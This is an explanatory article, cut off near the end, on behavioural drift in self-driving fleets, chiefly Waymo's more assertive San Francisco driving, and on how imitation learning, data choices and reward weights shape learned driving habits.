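# Behavioural drift in self-driving cars: why learned driving policies can come to drive like people

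## What behavioural drift means in a self-driving fleet

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving car. Engineers once wrote much of that software by hand, as explicit rules. Companies now train large parts of it on recordings of driving and in simulation, so how a car drives depends on its training data and on what the training rewarded, as well as on anything engineers wrote down. *Behavioural drift* is a change in how a fleet drives, or a departure from what its designers intended, that no written requirement called for. It can be as slight as moving off a moment earlier at a crossing, but it can also break traffic law.

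The best-known example involves Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Its cars carry passengers without a driver, and for years people in San Francisco knew them for being too polite. Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, said in a National Public Radio interview that if a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would always let the other car go first. Connecticut Public published the transcript as *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

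### The San Francisco reports

In 2025 that reputation began to change. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride to show the changes he had recorded in the cars' driving. According to SFist, a local news site that summarised the Chronicle's article, the cars now made rolling starts at crosswalks, creeping forward once a pedestrian had nearly cleared the roadway. Most human drivers do the same, although the rules technically forbid it.

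In December, the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quoted a driver who had followed two Waymos through a two-lane tunnel in September and watched them change lanes at the same time. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. In the Pacific Heights district, a Waymo pulled away from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. The article's subheading also describes the cars as "flooring it the second the light goes green", but the body gives no example at a traffic light.

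The clearest breach of the law happened in late September 2025 in San Bruno, a suburb south of San Francisco. Officers looking for drunk drivers saw a Waymo make a U-turn despite a sign forbidding it, and pulled the car over. Newsday (2025) reported that they didn't write a ticket because they could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. They contacted Waymo about what they called a "glitch".

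Waymo had been aiming for at least part of this change, although the stories alone suggest a fleet that picked up bad habits by itself. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said it needed this to scale up in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt the traffic around them. David Margines, another product director, had already told the Chronicle something similar. In SFist's summary, engineers had been testing various behaviours to get riders to their destinations sooner, and Waymo's data showed that driving more like humans had made the cars safer. SFist added that it had not seen those data.

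The aim is also old. Fortune (2015) reported that Google was designing its prototypes to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. Chris Urmson, who then led the project, had called the cars "a little more cautious than they need to be", and human drivers had rear-ended them in 12 of their 16 minor accidents.

Bindley said on the radio that Waymo was clear nobody there had set out to make its cars break rules. The San Francisco case therefore mixes a change in driving style that Waymo wanted with several acts that it does not claim to have wanted, and it is hard to separate the two.

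The fleet did not become uniformly bold. A Washington Post columnist complained that Waymos failed to stop for him at a crosswalk, but according to Slashdot's summary, some of his friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (May 2026), a reader still described the cars freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles.

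### How a learned driving system works

In the car at the crosswalk, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed a model that locates the pedestrian, the kerb and the other vehicles. The software predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, then proposes a *trajectory*, a planned path with a speed at each point. A final stage checks the trajectory and can reject it. The cycle repeats continually.

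A change in any of these stages could make the car start earlier. If a new prediction model assigned a higher probability to the pedestrian continuing to walk, the car would move off sooner, even though the planning stage had not changed.

A self-driving car's *driving policy* is the part of the system that maps what the car perceives to what it does next. The policy can be hand-written code, which an engineer can read, or a learned neural network. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and engineers find out what it does mostly by running it.

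*Imitation learning* trains the policy to reproduce recorded driving by adjusting the network's weights to shrink the gap between its output and what the recorded driver did. The method is attractive because the recordings take the place of a definition of good driving, but for the same reason the policy can learn a driver's bad habits along with the good ones.

A *reward* is a score for what happens when the policy acts, such as points for progress and a penalty for harsh braking. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries many actions, and training makes those that score well more likely. The reward defines what counts as success, and the policy learns how to achieve it through training.

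In *closed-loop simulation*, other road users react to what the car does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares the alternative, replaying recorded traffic, to stepping into a video. The other cars move but do not react to the car being trained. A policy cannot learn from a replay that a merge forces another car to brake, so reinforcement learning for driving depends on closed-loop simulation.

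Waymo uses all of these. Its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, explained why in a March 2026 podcast interview, Cheeky Pint's *The 20-year journey to fully autonomous cars with Dmitri Dolgov of Waymo*. He said a company can take an off-the-shelf model that handles images and text, fine-tune it to output trajectories, and get a system that drives well in ordinary conditions but remains orders of magnitude short of what driving without a human requires. He also said that imitating human drivers is not enough. Waymo adds reinforcement learning in a realistic simulator and uses another model to evaluate how good the driving is.

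All of this relies on one large network, which Waymo calls its foundation model and adapts to several jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the design. A fast component merges the camera, lidar and radar data and identifies objects. A slower one, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lanes around the fire are physically clear. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

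Waymo's engineers turn the foundation model into three large "teacher" models: a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic that reviews driving logs and flags poor behaviour. The teachers are too big to run in a car, so engineers *distil* each one by training a smaller "student" model to reproduce much of what it does. The Driver's student runs onboard, where a separate validation layer checks the trajectories it proposes. A habit seen on the road could have come from the foundation model, the teacher's training or distillation, and engineers can't tell which just by watching the car.

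Tesla relies more on a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work. He said Tesla used to prefer separate modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The company replaced its old code with an end-to-end design, which turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

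The contrast with Waymo is smaller than the two companies' supporters tend to suggest. As Understanding AI points out, Waymo also trains its network end to end, using errors in the final driving decision to correct every component. Waymo adds explicit intermediate results, such as a list of objects and a map of the road, which other software can check. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. As Axios noted, he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Both companies now run cars whose manner of driving engineers cannot simply look up in the code.

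### How a fleet's driving changes

A *release* is a version of the driving software that the operator sends to the fleet. It can give thousands of cars the same new habit within days, whereas human drivers change their habits one person at a time.

*January 2023 Software Release* (2023), from General Motors' former robotaxi company Cruise, announced a new planning model that made driving about 20% smoother, with more decisive left turns and "more human-like behavior at yellow traffic lights". Cruise reported a 75% improvement in behaviour at yellow lights on its internal benchmarks. The release notes do not define human-like behaviour at a yellow light, which could mean braking earlier or driving through more often.

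Waymo describes the work between releases as a loop. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Engineers generate better alternatives to those episodes, train the Driver on them and test the result in simulation. The new version goes out to the cars only after the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo's cars almost certainly don't learn while they drive. Neither *Demonstrably Safe AI* nor the *10 AI Lessons* states that the onboard weights stay fixed between releases, but the loop would make little sense if cars could bypass the review by retraining themselves on the road. Dolgov described the work inside the car as inference, which means running a finished model. In slides for the machine-learning conference MLSys, Waymo listed the delay between new driving data and retrained models as one of its main engineering challenges, a delay that cars wouldn't have if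 they learned on the road.

Regulators have treated learning in individual cars as a separate problem. At a session of GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, a speaker listed continuous learning in a single vehicle, as opposed to a whole fleet, among the unresolved issues. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records the working party's view that a new version of AI software needs fresh approval if it affects a vehicle's type approval, the official clearance many countries require before sale. The United States does not use type approval, so this principle does not apply to Waymo's American fleet.

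A self-driving car's behaviour can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. Waymo continuously updates its maps and uses them as one input to its driving models, so a corrected map could change what a car does on a given street without a new release. The same network will also drive differently when the traffic around it behaves differently.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. It now has far more data from its own driverless cars and uses it for training, so one release's habits could in principle carry over into the next. That depends on whether the Critic flags them as faults. A rolling start, for example, would survive if the Critic scored it as smooth and efficient.

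### Three things that people call drift

The word covers three different events, and arguments about San Francisco often slide from one to another.

People sometimes use "behavioural drift" to mean that a new release drives differently from the last one. An outsider can establish this by comparing the same manoeuvre before and after an update, without knowing what the company wanted. The change may be intentional.

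"Behavioural drift" sometimes means that the policy departs from what its designers intended. A policy can do this from its first day on the road, without changing over time. Showing such a departure requires knowing what the designers intended, but operators publish their intentions only in general terms, such as respect for the rules of the road.

In the third case, the policy stays the same while the world around it changes. This is what machine-learning engineers usually mean by drift. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo's cars appeared to stop in intersections and active traffic lanes during a power outage in San Francisco. The cars themselves may not have changed. Expansion has a similar effect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's spread to 15 American cities kept bringing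 its cars into situations they had "no script to handle".

Recent incidents show how hard it can be to tell these apart from outside. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A week earlier, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) described a Waymo trying to get around highway patrol cars on Interstate 280. Construction zones and police blockades are unusual conditions, so the incidents fit a fixed policy meeting situations it can't handle. They would look the same if a new release had made the cars more willing to pass obstacles. Neither report gives a technical cause.

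### A test with four answers

It is more useful to ask how a car acquired an observed behaviour. There are four possible answers, and each requires different evidence.

| Origin | How the behaviour arose | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Written as a rule | An engineer specified the manoeuvre | The code or specification, or an operator's statement that names the manoeuvre |
| Chosen as a goal, with the details learned | The operator asked for an outcome, such as less hesitation, and training found the means | A stated goal, together with rewards, data or metrics that favour it |
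| Learned without being sought | The training data or the reward favoured a habit that nobody had asked for | The habit's presence in the data, and its disappearance after retraining without it |
| Produced by parts interacting | Each part did its own job, and the behaviour came from the combination or from an encounter with other road users | Logs from every part, and a replay with one part changed |

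A developer can choose a goal for its cars while the cars learn the details from data. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) reports a mild example from San Francisco. Waymo wanted its cars to fit the local driving character, and they learned to drive slightly slower up steep slopes because the data showed that people there do.

The best account of a system learning something nobody sought comes from Dolgov, who told Cheeky Pint that he had been surprised by what he saw in logs: "It does things that I didn't think it was capable of doing." He described a car nudging around a bus that had stopped partly across its lane. The system detected a pedestrian on the far side of the bus, where no sensor should have reached, and the car slowed and gave more room before the person emerged. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence. But lidar pulses had bounced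 under the bus and returned a faint, noisy trace of moving feet, which was enough for the models to infer a person and predict their path.

The surprise was welcome and concerned perception, so it is not evidence that assertive driving also surprised Waymo. But Dolgov, who had worked on the project since 2009, could not tell from the design what the trained system would do. The explanation came afterwards, from the data, and an unwelcome habit could arise just as unexpectedly.

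### What the test shows about San Francisco

Ludwick told Bindley that traffic rules can conflict, since a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go around it, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This behaviour is fairly easy to distinguish from drift because Waymo specifically chose it. Its engineers may have written an exception or trained the behaviour in, but either way the cars do what their designers wanted.

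The rolling starts at crosswalks look most like a case where Waymo chose the goal and the cars learned the details. Margines confirmed the general aim of making the cars hesitate less, and a car built that way would tend to move off earlier. In Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, Margines explains that the specialists who drive the cars to train them had to balance obeying every traffic law with getting passengers there in reasonable time. If that is right, the demonstrations already contained a compromise, and a policy trained on them would have learned whatever small liberties the specialists took. The account is third-hand, though, because Highways News drew on the Daily Mail, which was retelling the Chronicle. Margines's reported remarks also don't establish whether anyone at Waymo asked for a car to move while a person was still in the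 crosswalk. Quick starts at green lights, if they happened, would follow from the same goal.

Only one witness reported the paired lane changes. They may not have been a fault, and they need not have involved coordination. Two cars running the same software release a few metres apart, in the same traffic, would tend to change lanes at the same moment. Or the cars may have interacted, with the first car's move changing the scene enough to trigger the second's. The two cars' logs would show which explanation is correct.

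There is only weak evidence that Waymos make rolling stops, where a car slows at a stop sign without quite halting. Bindley heard it from a resident who had heard it from a friend, and Waymo says that it designs its cars to come to a full stop. If the cars do make them, rolling stops are the most obvious candidate for an unwanted habit learned from people, because any large sample of human driving will contain many of them. In The Journal's *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), the podcast's host suggested to Bindley that the cars were not just picking up the rolling stop on their own, and she said she did not think they were. This was a reporter's impression after talking to the company, and she had no access to the training data, which is where the answer would be.

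*Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'* (Sweeney, 2025) reports that, after police stopped the car for the U-turn, Waymo said it designs its system to follow the rules of the road. That makes it hard to explain the U-turn by a written rule or a chosen goal. The remaining explanations are all plausible. The perception model may have missed the sign, or the map may have lacked it. The route may have included a U-turn, which the driving policy carried out and the onboard check failed to block. Or the policy may have learned from human drivers that people make such turns late at night on empty roads. Waymo said it was looking into the incident, and Ludwick later declined to discuss individual cases of rule-breaking.

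None of the reports in these cases gives a rate. Dolgov put the fleet in March 2026 at about 3,000 cars, covering more than 4 million driverless miles a week. At that mileage, a manoeuvre that occurred once in 100,000 miles would happen about 40 times a week, often where someone could film it. A growing fleet will therefore produce more sightings of strange driving even if each car drives exactly as before. Waymo's headline figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers does not provide such a rate, because crash totals do not measure how often a car creeps or fails to signal. To show that the cars changed, and when, an outsider would need the release dates and counts of the same manoeuvre per mile before and after each release.

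## How imitation learning copies human driving habits

If Waymo's cars do roll through stop signs, the habit could have come directly from recordings of people. The simplest form of imitation learning, *behavioural cloning*, treats whatever the recorded driver did as the right answer. Engineers split the recordings into pairs, each containing a situation (the road layout, the lights, and the positions and speeds of everything nearby) and the action the driver took next. They then train the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

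Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use such a policy as a human anchor for reinforcement learning, and they write the cloning objective in its usual form:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(o,a)\in D} -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here *D* is the set of recordings, *o* is the situation, *a* is the recorded action, and π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that a policy with weights θ assigns to that action. The negative logarithm makes the loss high when this probability is low. The loss is about 0.2 for a recorded action with a probability of 0.8, and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training therefore corrects the policy most strongly when it assigns a near-zero probability to something people actually do.

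The formula has no term for traffic law or safety, so rolling through a stop sign counts as correct in the same way as a full stop.

A perfect learner would have unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to fit them. In any given situation, its average loss would be lowest only when the probability it gave each action equalled the share of drivers who took that action. It would therefore reproduce the human distribution, including unlawful habits at the rate people practise them. Its loss would never fall to zero, because people in identical situations do different things.

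### A hundred drivers at a stop sign

The car's behaviour then depends on how engineers turn those probabilities into one action. Suppose the recordings contain 100 drivers at the same stop sign, of whom 80 roll through at 3 mph and 20 stop. Suppose also that when a light turns green, 60 drivers move off after one second, 30 after two, and 10, who were looking at their phones, after five.

| How the policy arrives at an action | At the stop sign | At the green light |
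|---|---|---|
| Predicts one value that minimises squared error | Always slows to 2.4 mph | Always waits 1.7 seconds |
| Samples from the distribution it learned | Stops 20% of the time | Waits one second 60% of the time, five seconds 10% of the time |
| Picks the likeliest action | Never stops | Always waits one second |

The 2.4 mph is the average of the recorded speeds, which is the value of *x* that minimizes 80(*x* − 3)² + 20*x*². None of the 100 people drove at that speed, and it isn't legal. Worse, if half of the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it.

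Sampling copies human driving most faithfully. A fleet that used it would have the same proportions of rolling stops and slow drivers as the human population.

A policy that picks the most likely action would turn a common human habit into a universal one. Only one driver in five stopped, so none of the cars do. At the green light, the same policy starts 0.7 seconds sooner than the average person because it leaves out the slow starters. The fleet would seem eager to somebody waiting in the next lane, although nobody asked for quick starts and the policy only copied what most people do.

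A policy that always picks the most likely action also drops rare habits. If 80 of the 100 drivers had stopped, every car using the policy would stop. Few drivers make a U-turn in front of a sign that forbids it, so such a policy would copy the illegal U-turn in San Bruno only if most of the recorded drivers in what it treated as the same situation had made one. That could happen if the policy missed the sign, since U-turns are common where they are legal.

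Published systems use versions of all these methods. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a policy with squared error on steering and a throttle and brake loss that amounts to squared error over the pedals' range. Waymo's early research model, ChauffeurNet, computed a probability for every point the car might occupy next and chose the most likely one. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, noted that engineers could instead sample from these probabilities to get different speed profiles, or restrict the choice so that the car strictly obeys speed limits. That restriction would be a rule added to the imitation, so it would work regardless of how the recorded drivers had behaved.

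### Small errors that grow

A real policy copies human driving imperfectly, and its errors change the situations it faces next. If it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, it must drive from a position that the human drivers rarely occupied. It has few training examples from that position, so it is more likely to make another error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes a learned policy makes. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations from the recordings, and a drive consists of *T* decisions, the expected number of mistakes can reach *T*²ε. In the worst case, one mistake puts the policy in an unfamiliar situation where every later decision is wrong too, so each of the *T* chances to make a first mistake can lead to up to *T*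 more. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving is 1,200 decisions. With one mistake in 100,000 decisions, the expected number per minute would be 0.012 if no mistake led to another, but about 14 in the worst case. Real driving is usually less severe than this. If a competent driver could get back to normal within a few steps of a mistake, the total grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the policy's error rate stays low in the situations its own driving leads to.

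DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) corrects a cloned policy by training it on the situations its own mistakes lead to. Engineers first train a policy by ordinary cloning and let it drive. It makes mistakes and reaches situations that the expert never would have reached. The expert labels those situations with the action they would have taken, and engineers add the labels to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat the cycle.

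Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Ordinary cloning did not improve as they added more laps by the human expert, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped from a distance, so the data had no examples of jumping from right beside one.

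Compounding error makes a car drive less like a person, so that it wanders, freezes or touches a kerb. It is therefore a poor explanation for rolling stops or prompt starts, which are human habits. A fleet that behaves like ordinary local drivers has probably succeeded in copying them.

### The wrong cue

A policy can also match the recordings very well by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network trained on images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road the light comes on only after the car has braked, so nothing prompts the network to start braking. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to rely on the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

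They call this *causal confusion*, and its sign is that extra information makes the driving worse. They cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than a policy without it. But when it drove, it needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the margins of error were wide.

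A learned policy is especially likely to rely on the car's own last action, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as a widespread form of causal confusion. During a 40-second wait at a red light, with ten decisions a second, a policy that repeats its last action gets 399 of the 400 decisions right but misses the one that matters, moving off. Bansal and colleagues warned that a network may also learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, in which case it never stops when it drives by itself. They countered this by hiding the car's past movement in half of the training examples.

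A false cue could explain why a Waymo at the four-way stop in Pacific Heights pulled away alongside the car next to it. In recordings of human driving, the way is often clear when a neighbouring car starts to move, so a policy could learn to rely on the neighbour instead of on whose turn it is. There is no public evidence that this happened in the Waymo case. Engineers could test for it by replaying the scene in simulation with the other car held still.

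In a test of this sort, Bansal and colleagues ran their final model through 20 simulated scenarios with and without a stop sign and another 20 with and without other vehicles. The model responded to the right cue in all of them.

### What ChauffeurNet added to copying

ChauffeurNet is several generations old but remains one of the clearest public accounts of why Waymo stopped relying on imitation alone. The researchers trained the model on about 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The model received a clean overhead drawing of the scene, so it did not have to interpret camera images. Even so, a policy trained only by imitation would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

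To teach the model to recover, the researchers took recorded paths and shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had been heading. Some of these altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, which gave the model examples that careful drivers never supply. The researchers also added penalties for overlapping another vehicle or leaving the road. For a random half of the training examples, they switched off the imitation terms, which reward the model for matching the human driver.

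In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the final model collided in 10%, while every other version collided in about half. The cloned baseline never recovered when it started off-centre on a bend, but the final model always did. However, the baseline predicted the human path more accurately than the final model on recordings of ordinary driving, so selecting for similarity to human drivers would have favoured the model that drove worse in simulation.

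The improvement had a side effect. In two simulated tests with a slow car ahead, the final model tried too aggressively to get around it and grazed the left edge of the road. A version that kept the imitation terms at half strength throughout handled the slow car better. Bansal and colleagues also listed over-aggressive passing in rare situations among the model's known failures. Nobody had sought this assertive driving, and it came from a model that had learned to rely less on its human examples, so bold manoeuvres are not necessarily copied from people.

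### Larger models copy more closely

By 2025 Waymo had far more driving data to learn from. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles. In all of it, safety drivers, the trained staff who sit at the wheel of test cars, were driving manually. The researchers excluded miles driven by the software, which they call a quality measure.

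Their models work much like language models, but predict small movements instead of words. Given five seconds of history, a model predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, one short step at a time, and training maximises the probability of what each of them actually did. The researchers trained 84 models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell steadily as computing power grew. The best way to use ten times as much computing power was to make the model about four times larger and the dataset about three times larger. For the same amount of computing power used in training, the best driving models were roughly 50 times smaller than the best language models. The researchers suggest that driving needs more examples because most of it is uneventful, so a model must train on a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

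They then let the models drive in closed-loop simulation, with some simulated road users able to react. Ten times a second the model proposed 128 possible trajectories, and a formula selected one:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y_i} \left[\text{average distance from } y_i \text{ to the other trajectories} - \alpha \cdot \text{extra progress of } y_i\right]$$

The distance term favours the trajectory most like all the others, so the formula comes close to a majority vote. In the stop-sign example, where 80% of the proposals would roll, the car rolls. The progress term favours trajectories that get further along the route, and engineers set its strength, α, by hand. Suppose that 60% of the proposals stop and 40% roll at 3 mph. Measured crudely by difference in speed, a stop is on average 1.2 mph from the rest and a roll 1.8 mph, so with α at zero the car stops. If the progress term favours the roll by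 more than the 0.6 gap, the car rolls every time. A modest preference for progress can therefore make every car adopt a minority habit without any retraining.

To make their comparison fair, Baniodeh and colleagues tuned α for each model so that all the models were about equally assertive relative to manual driving. The study shows that Waymo's researchers could measure assertiveness and adjust it with a single number, which would be useful to anyone who wanted "confidently assertive" cars. It does not show that Waymo's cars on the road choose trajectories this way.

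The study counted a simulated drive as a failure if the policy caused a collision, or if the car made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the models grew, but because the published count combines all three kinds, it does not by itself show that collisions fell. It does show that larger models drove more like Waymo's safety drivers, which is different from obeying the law more strictly.

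Baniodeh and colleagues found that prediction and driving improved together, whereas the ChauffeurNet model that drove better was worse at prediction. They attribute the difference from earlier work to changing only the scale, while previous studies compared models that differed in several ways at once. Their definition of good driving probably also helped, because it rewarded driving like a person.

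This suggests a mundane explanation for part of what people in San Francisco noticed. If a fleet starts out driving more timidly than people and its model of human driving gets more accurate, its cars will hesitate less from one release to the next, even if the training goal and the recordings stay the same. Waymo has not published release-by-release figures that would show whether this happened.

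### Whose driving the model copies

An operator has a good deal of control over a policy's habits before training starts, because it chooses the recordings. Waymo's safety drivers are employees whom it can instruct, and they drove in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Cornelisse and colleagues also chose selectively from Waymo's public dataset, copying only the test car's path in each scene because it is typically the best-quality path available.

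Training on careful drivers does not keep the public's habits out of a model, though. Waymo's 2025 models learned to predict both the test car and the road users around it. When Baniodeh and colleagues withheld the test car's own path from training, the models could still predict it reasonably well from what they had learned about other road users. Ten miles of observed driving were worth about two to three miles of demonstration. All the observations came from Waymo's own test cars, so the rate might differ for other footage. Still, a network built this way has learned from many ordinary drivers at stop signs, and its final training determines how much of their behaviour shows in its driving.

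The mix of cities in the training data also affects what a policy learns. If 90% of drivers roll through stop signs in one city and 40% in another, a policy that can tell the cities apart, perhaps by their street layouts, can learn both habits. Otherwise it will learn a blend that depends on how many clips came from each city, so adding a new city to the data could change how the policy drives in an old one.

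Tesla had a different problem because its recordings came from its customers, who did not always drive well. According to passages from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, reproduced by Greenspun (2023), human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla trained the network only on situations that the driver had handled well, and the network started to work well after about a million clips.

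A five-star driver is smooth and prompt, but passengers do not usually take off a star for a rolling stop. The limits of this filter showed in August 2023, when Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which used the end-to-end design. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* that the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who was sitting beside Musk, said that only 0.5% of people really stop at stop signs. Tesla had already had to recall software over rolling stops in 2022, and Musk said the company had trained the new system to stop because regulators insisted.

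The 0.5% figure comes from a spoken remark that reporters interpreted differently. In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first says 5%, and his colleague corrects him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. If that is what he meant, the share of individual stops that are complete could be much higher. Both men also had a reason to stress the number, since they were using it to illustrate how regulation affected their work.

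If Kothari's version is right, a sampling policy trained on unfiltered clips would stop fully at one sign in 200. A policy that always picks the most likely action would never stop fully unless each full stop in the data counted about 200 times as much as each roll. Neither outlet reports how Tesla found or made its examples of full stops. The company had to deliberately override its customers' habits, and it had not entirely succeeded by the day of the livestream.

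Kieto's study in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows how much a designer can shape a policy by deciding what goes into the recordings. The demonstrator was the simulator's autopilot, whose turns were random. Kieto wrote a program that listed every starting point on two small maps and worked out which turns were possible at the next junction. The program then started the car slightly off-centre, let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds, and kept the clip only if the car had made a turn that was still needed. This produced 448 clips, totalling about 3.3 hours.

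In Kieto's own runs, the policy trained on these clips drove for hours without a collision, including on routes it had not been trained on. It also drove in an unfamiliar town and sometimes returned to the road after leaving it. Kieto presents these results as observations, without logged rates. The car was always alone on the road, and the simulator gave the policy an exact map and the car's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate.

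The autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs while recording the clips, so the policy had no examples of stopping for a red light to learn from. Although Kieto had balanced the clips by type of turn, 89% of the training examples still showed the car going straight, because a junction takes up only a few seconds of each clip. The policy's steering and pedal errors were larger on turns. Routine data cleaning can also make some behaviour rarer in the training data. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, removed long stretches in which the car stood still. This is sensible because nothing happens in them, but it also removes many examples of waiting.

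### When the fleet supplies the data

In March 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving 4 million driverless miles a week. At that rate, it covers the total distance in the 2025 scaling study in about ten days. Waymo now has far more driverless data than manually driven data, so one might expect human habits to fade.

Copying alone would not make these human habits fade, even when the training recordings come from the cars themselves. Suppose again that a sampling policy has learned to roll through 80% of stop signs. Its logs will show 80% rolls, and a new policy trained on those logs will learn the same rate, however many times the process is repeated. If the cars instead always pick the most likely action, the logs will show only rolls. The data will then have no trace of the 20% of human drivers who stopped, and further copying from the fleet cannot restore it.

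The Critic in Waymo's training loop can change a habit that copying alone would preserve. If it flagged half of the rolling stops in each round and full stops replaced them, the rate of rolling stops would fall from 80% to 40%, then 20%, then 10%. If it instead flagged half of the full stops as needless hesitation and rolling stops replaced them, the rate would rise from 80% to 90%, then 95%. Reinforcement learning after imitation can also make a habit more or less common.

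Waymo's loop resembles DAgger. The policy drives, reaches situations that its own actions created, and receives better actions for them, which is a good way to reduce compounding error. But in DAgger a human expert supplies the better actions, while Waymo's loop generates alternatives and the Critic then checks them in simulation. The standard for good driving is therefore at least partly what a model scores highly, rather than what a person did. People may still have strongly influenced that model's standard. Waymo wrote in *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve* (2023) that it used machine learning to make its driving "smooth and human-like".

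Driverless cars also record the human drivers around them in traffic, and the 2025 study found that a model can learn to drive partly from recordings of those drivers. The supply of human examples therefore grows with the fleet, although more and more of them show people reacting to a Waymo.

Waymo has not said what share of its Driver's training now comes from safety drivers, the fleet's unedited logs or corrected episodes. Those shares matter more than total mileage, because a fleet that trains mostly on its unedited logs would preserve its early habits, while one that trains mostly on corrected episodes would take on whatever driving the Critic rates highly.

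## How rewards make a driving policy more assertive

Imitation gives a policy no measure of what a lost second or a crash is worth. Reinforcement learning needs one, and the reward supplies it. A typical driving reward combines four terms at each step of a simulated drive:

$$R = w_p \cdot \text{progress} - w_c \cdot \text{collision} - w_r \cdot \text{rule-breaking} - w_d \cdot \text{discomfort}$$

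Each *w* is a weight, a number that engineers choose. Progress might be the number of metres travelled along the route. The collision term is zero unless the car hits something, and the rule-breaking term is zero unless the car breaks a rule, for example by running a red light. Discomfort rises with hard braking and sharp steering. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a whole drive.

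The ratios between the weights determine how assertive the best policy is, even though none of these terms measures assertiveness. Doubling all four weights doubles the score of every possible drive, so the ranking of drives stays the same, but doubling only the progress weight doubles the reward lost by waiting relative to the penalty for a crash or a broken rule.

*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests a simulator with simple planners that choose their paths by the score −10*C* − *O* − *R* + 0.0001*P*. *C* is 1 at any step when the car is in a collision, *O* is 1 when it is too close to the road edge, *R* is 1 when it has strayed from its route, and *P* is progress. If *P* is in metres, one step of collision cancels 100 kilometres of progress, so a planner that crashed once every 100 kilometres would score about the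 same as one that never moved.

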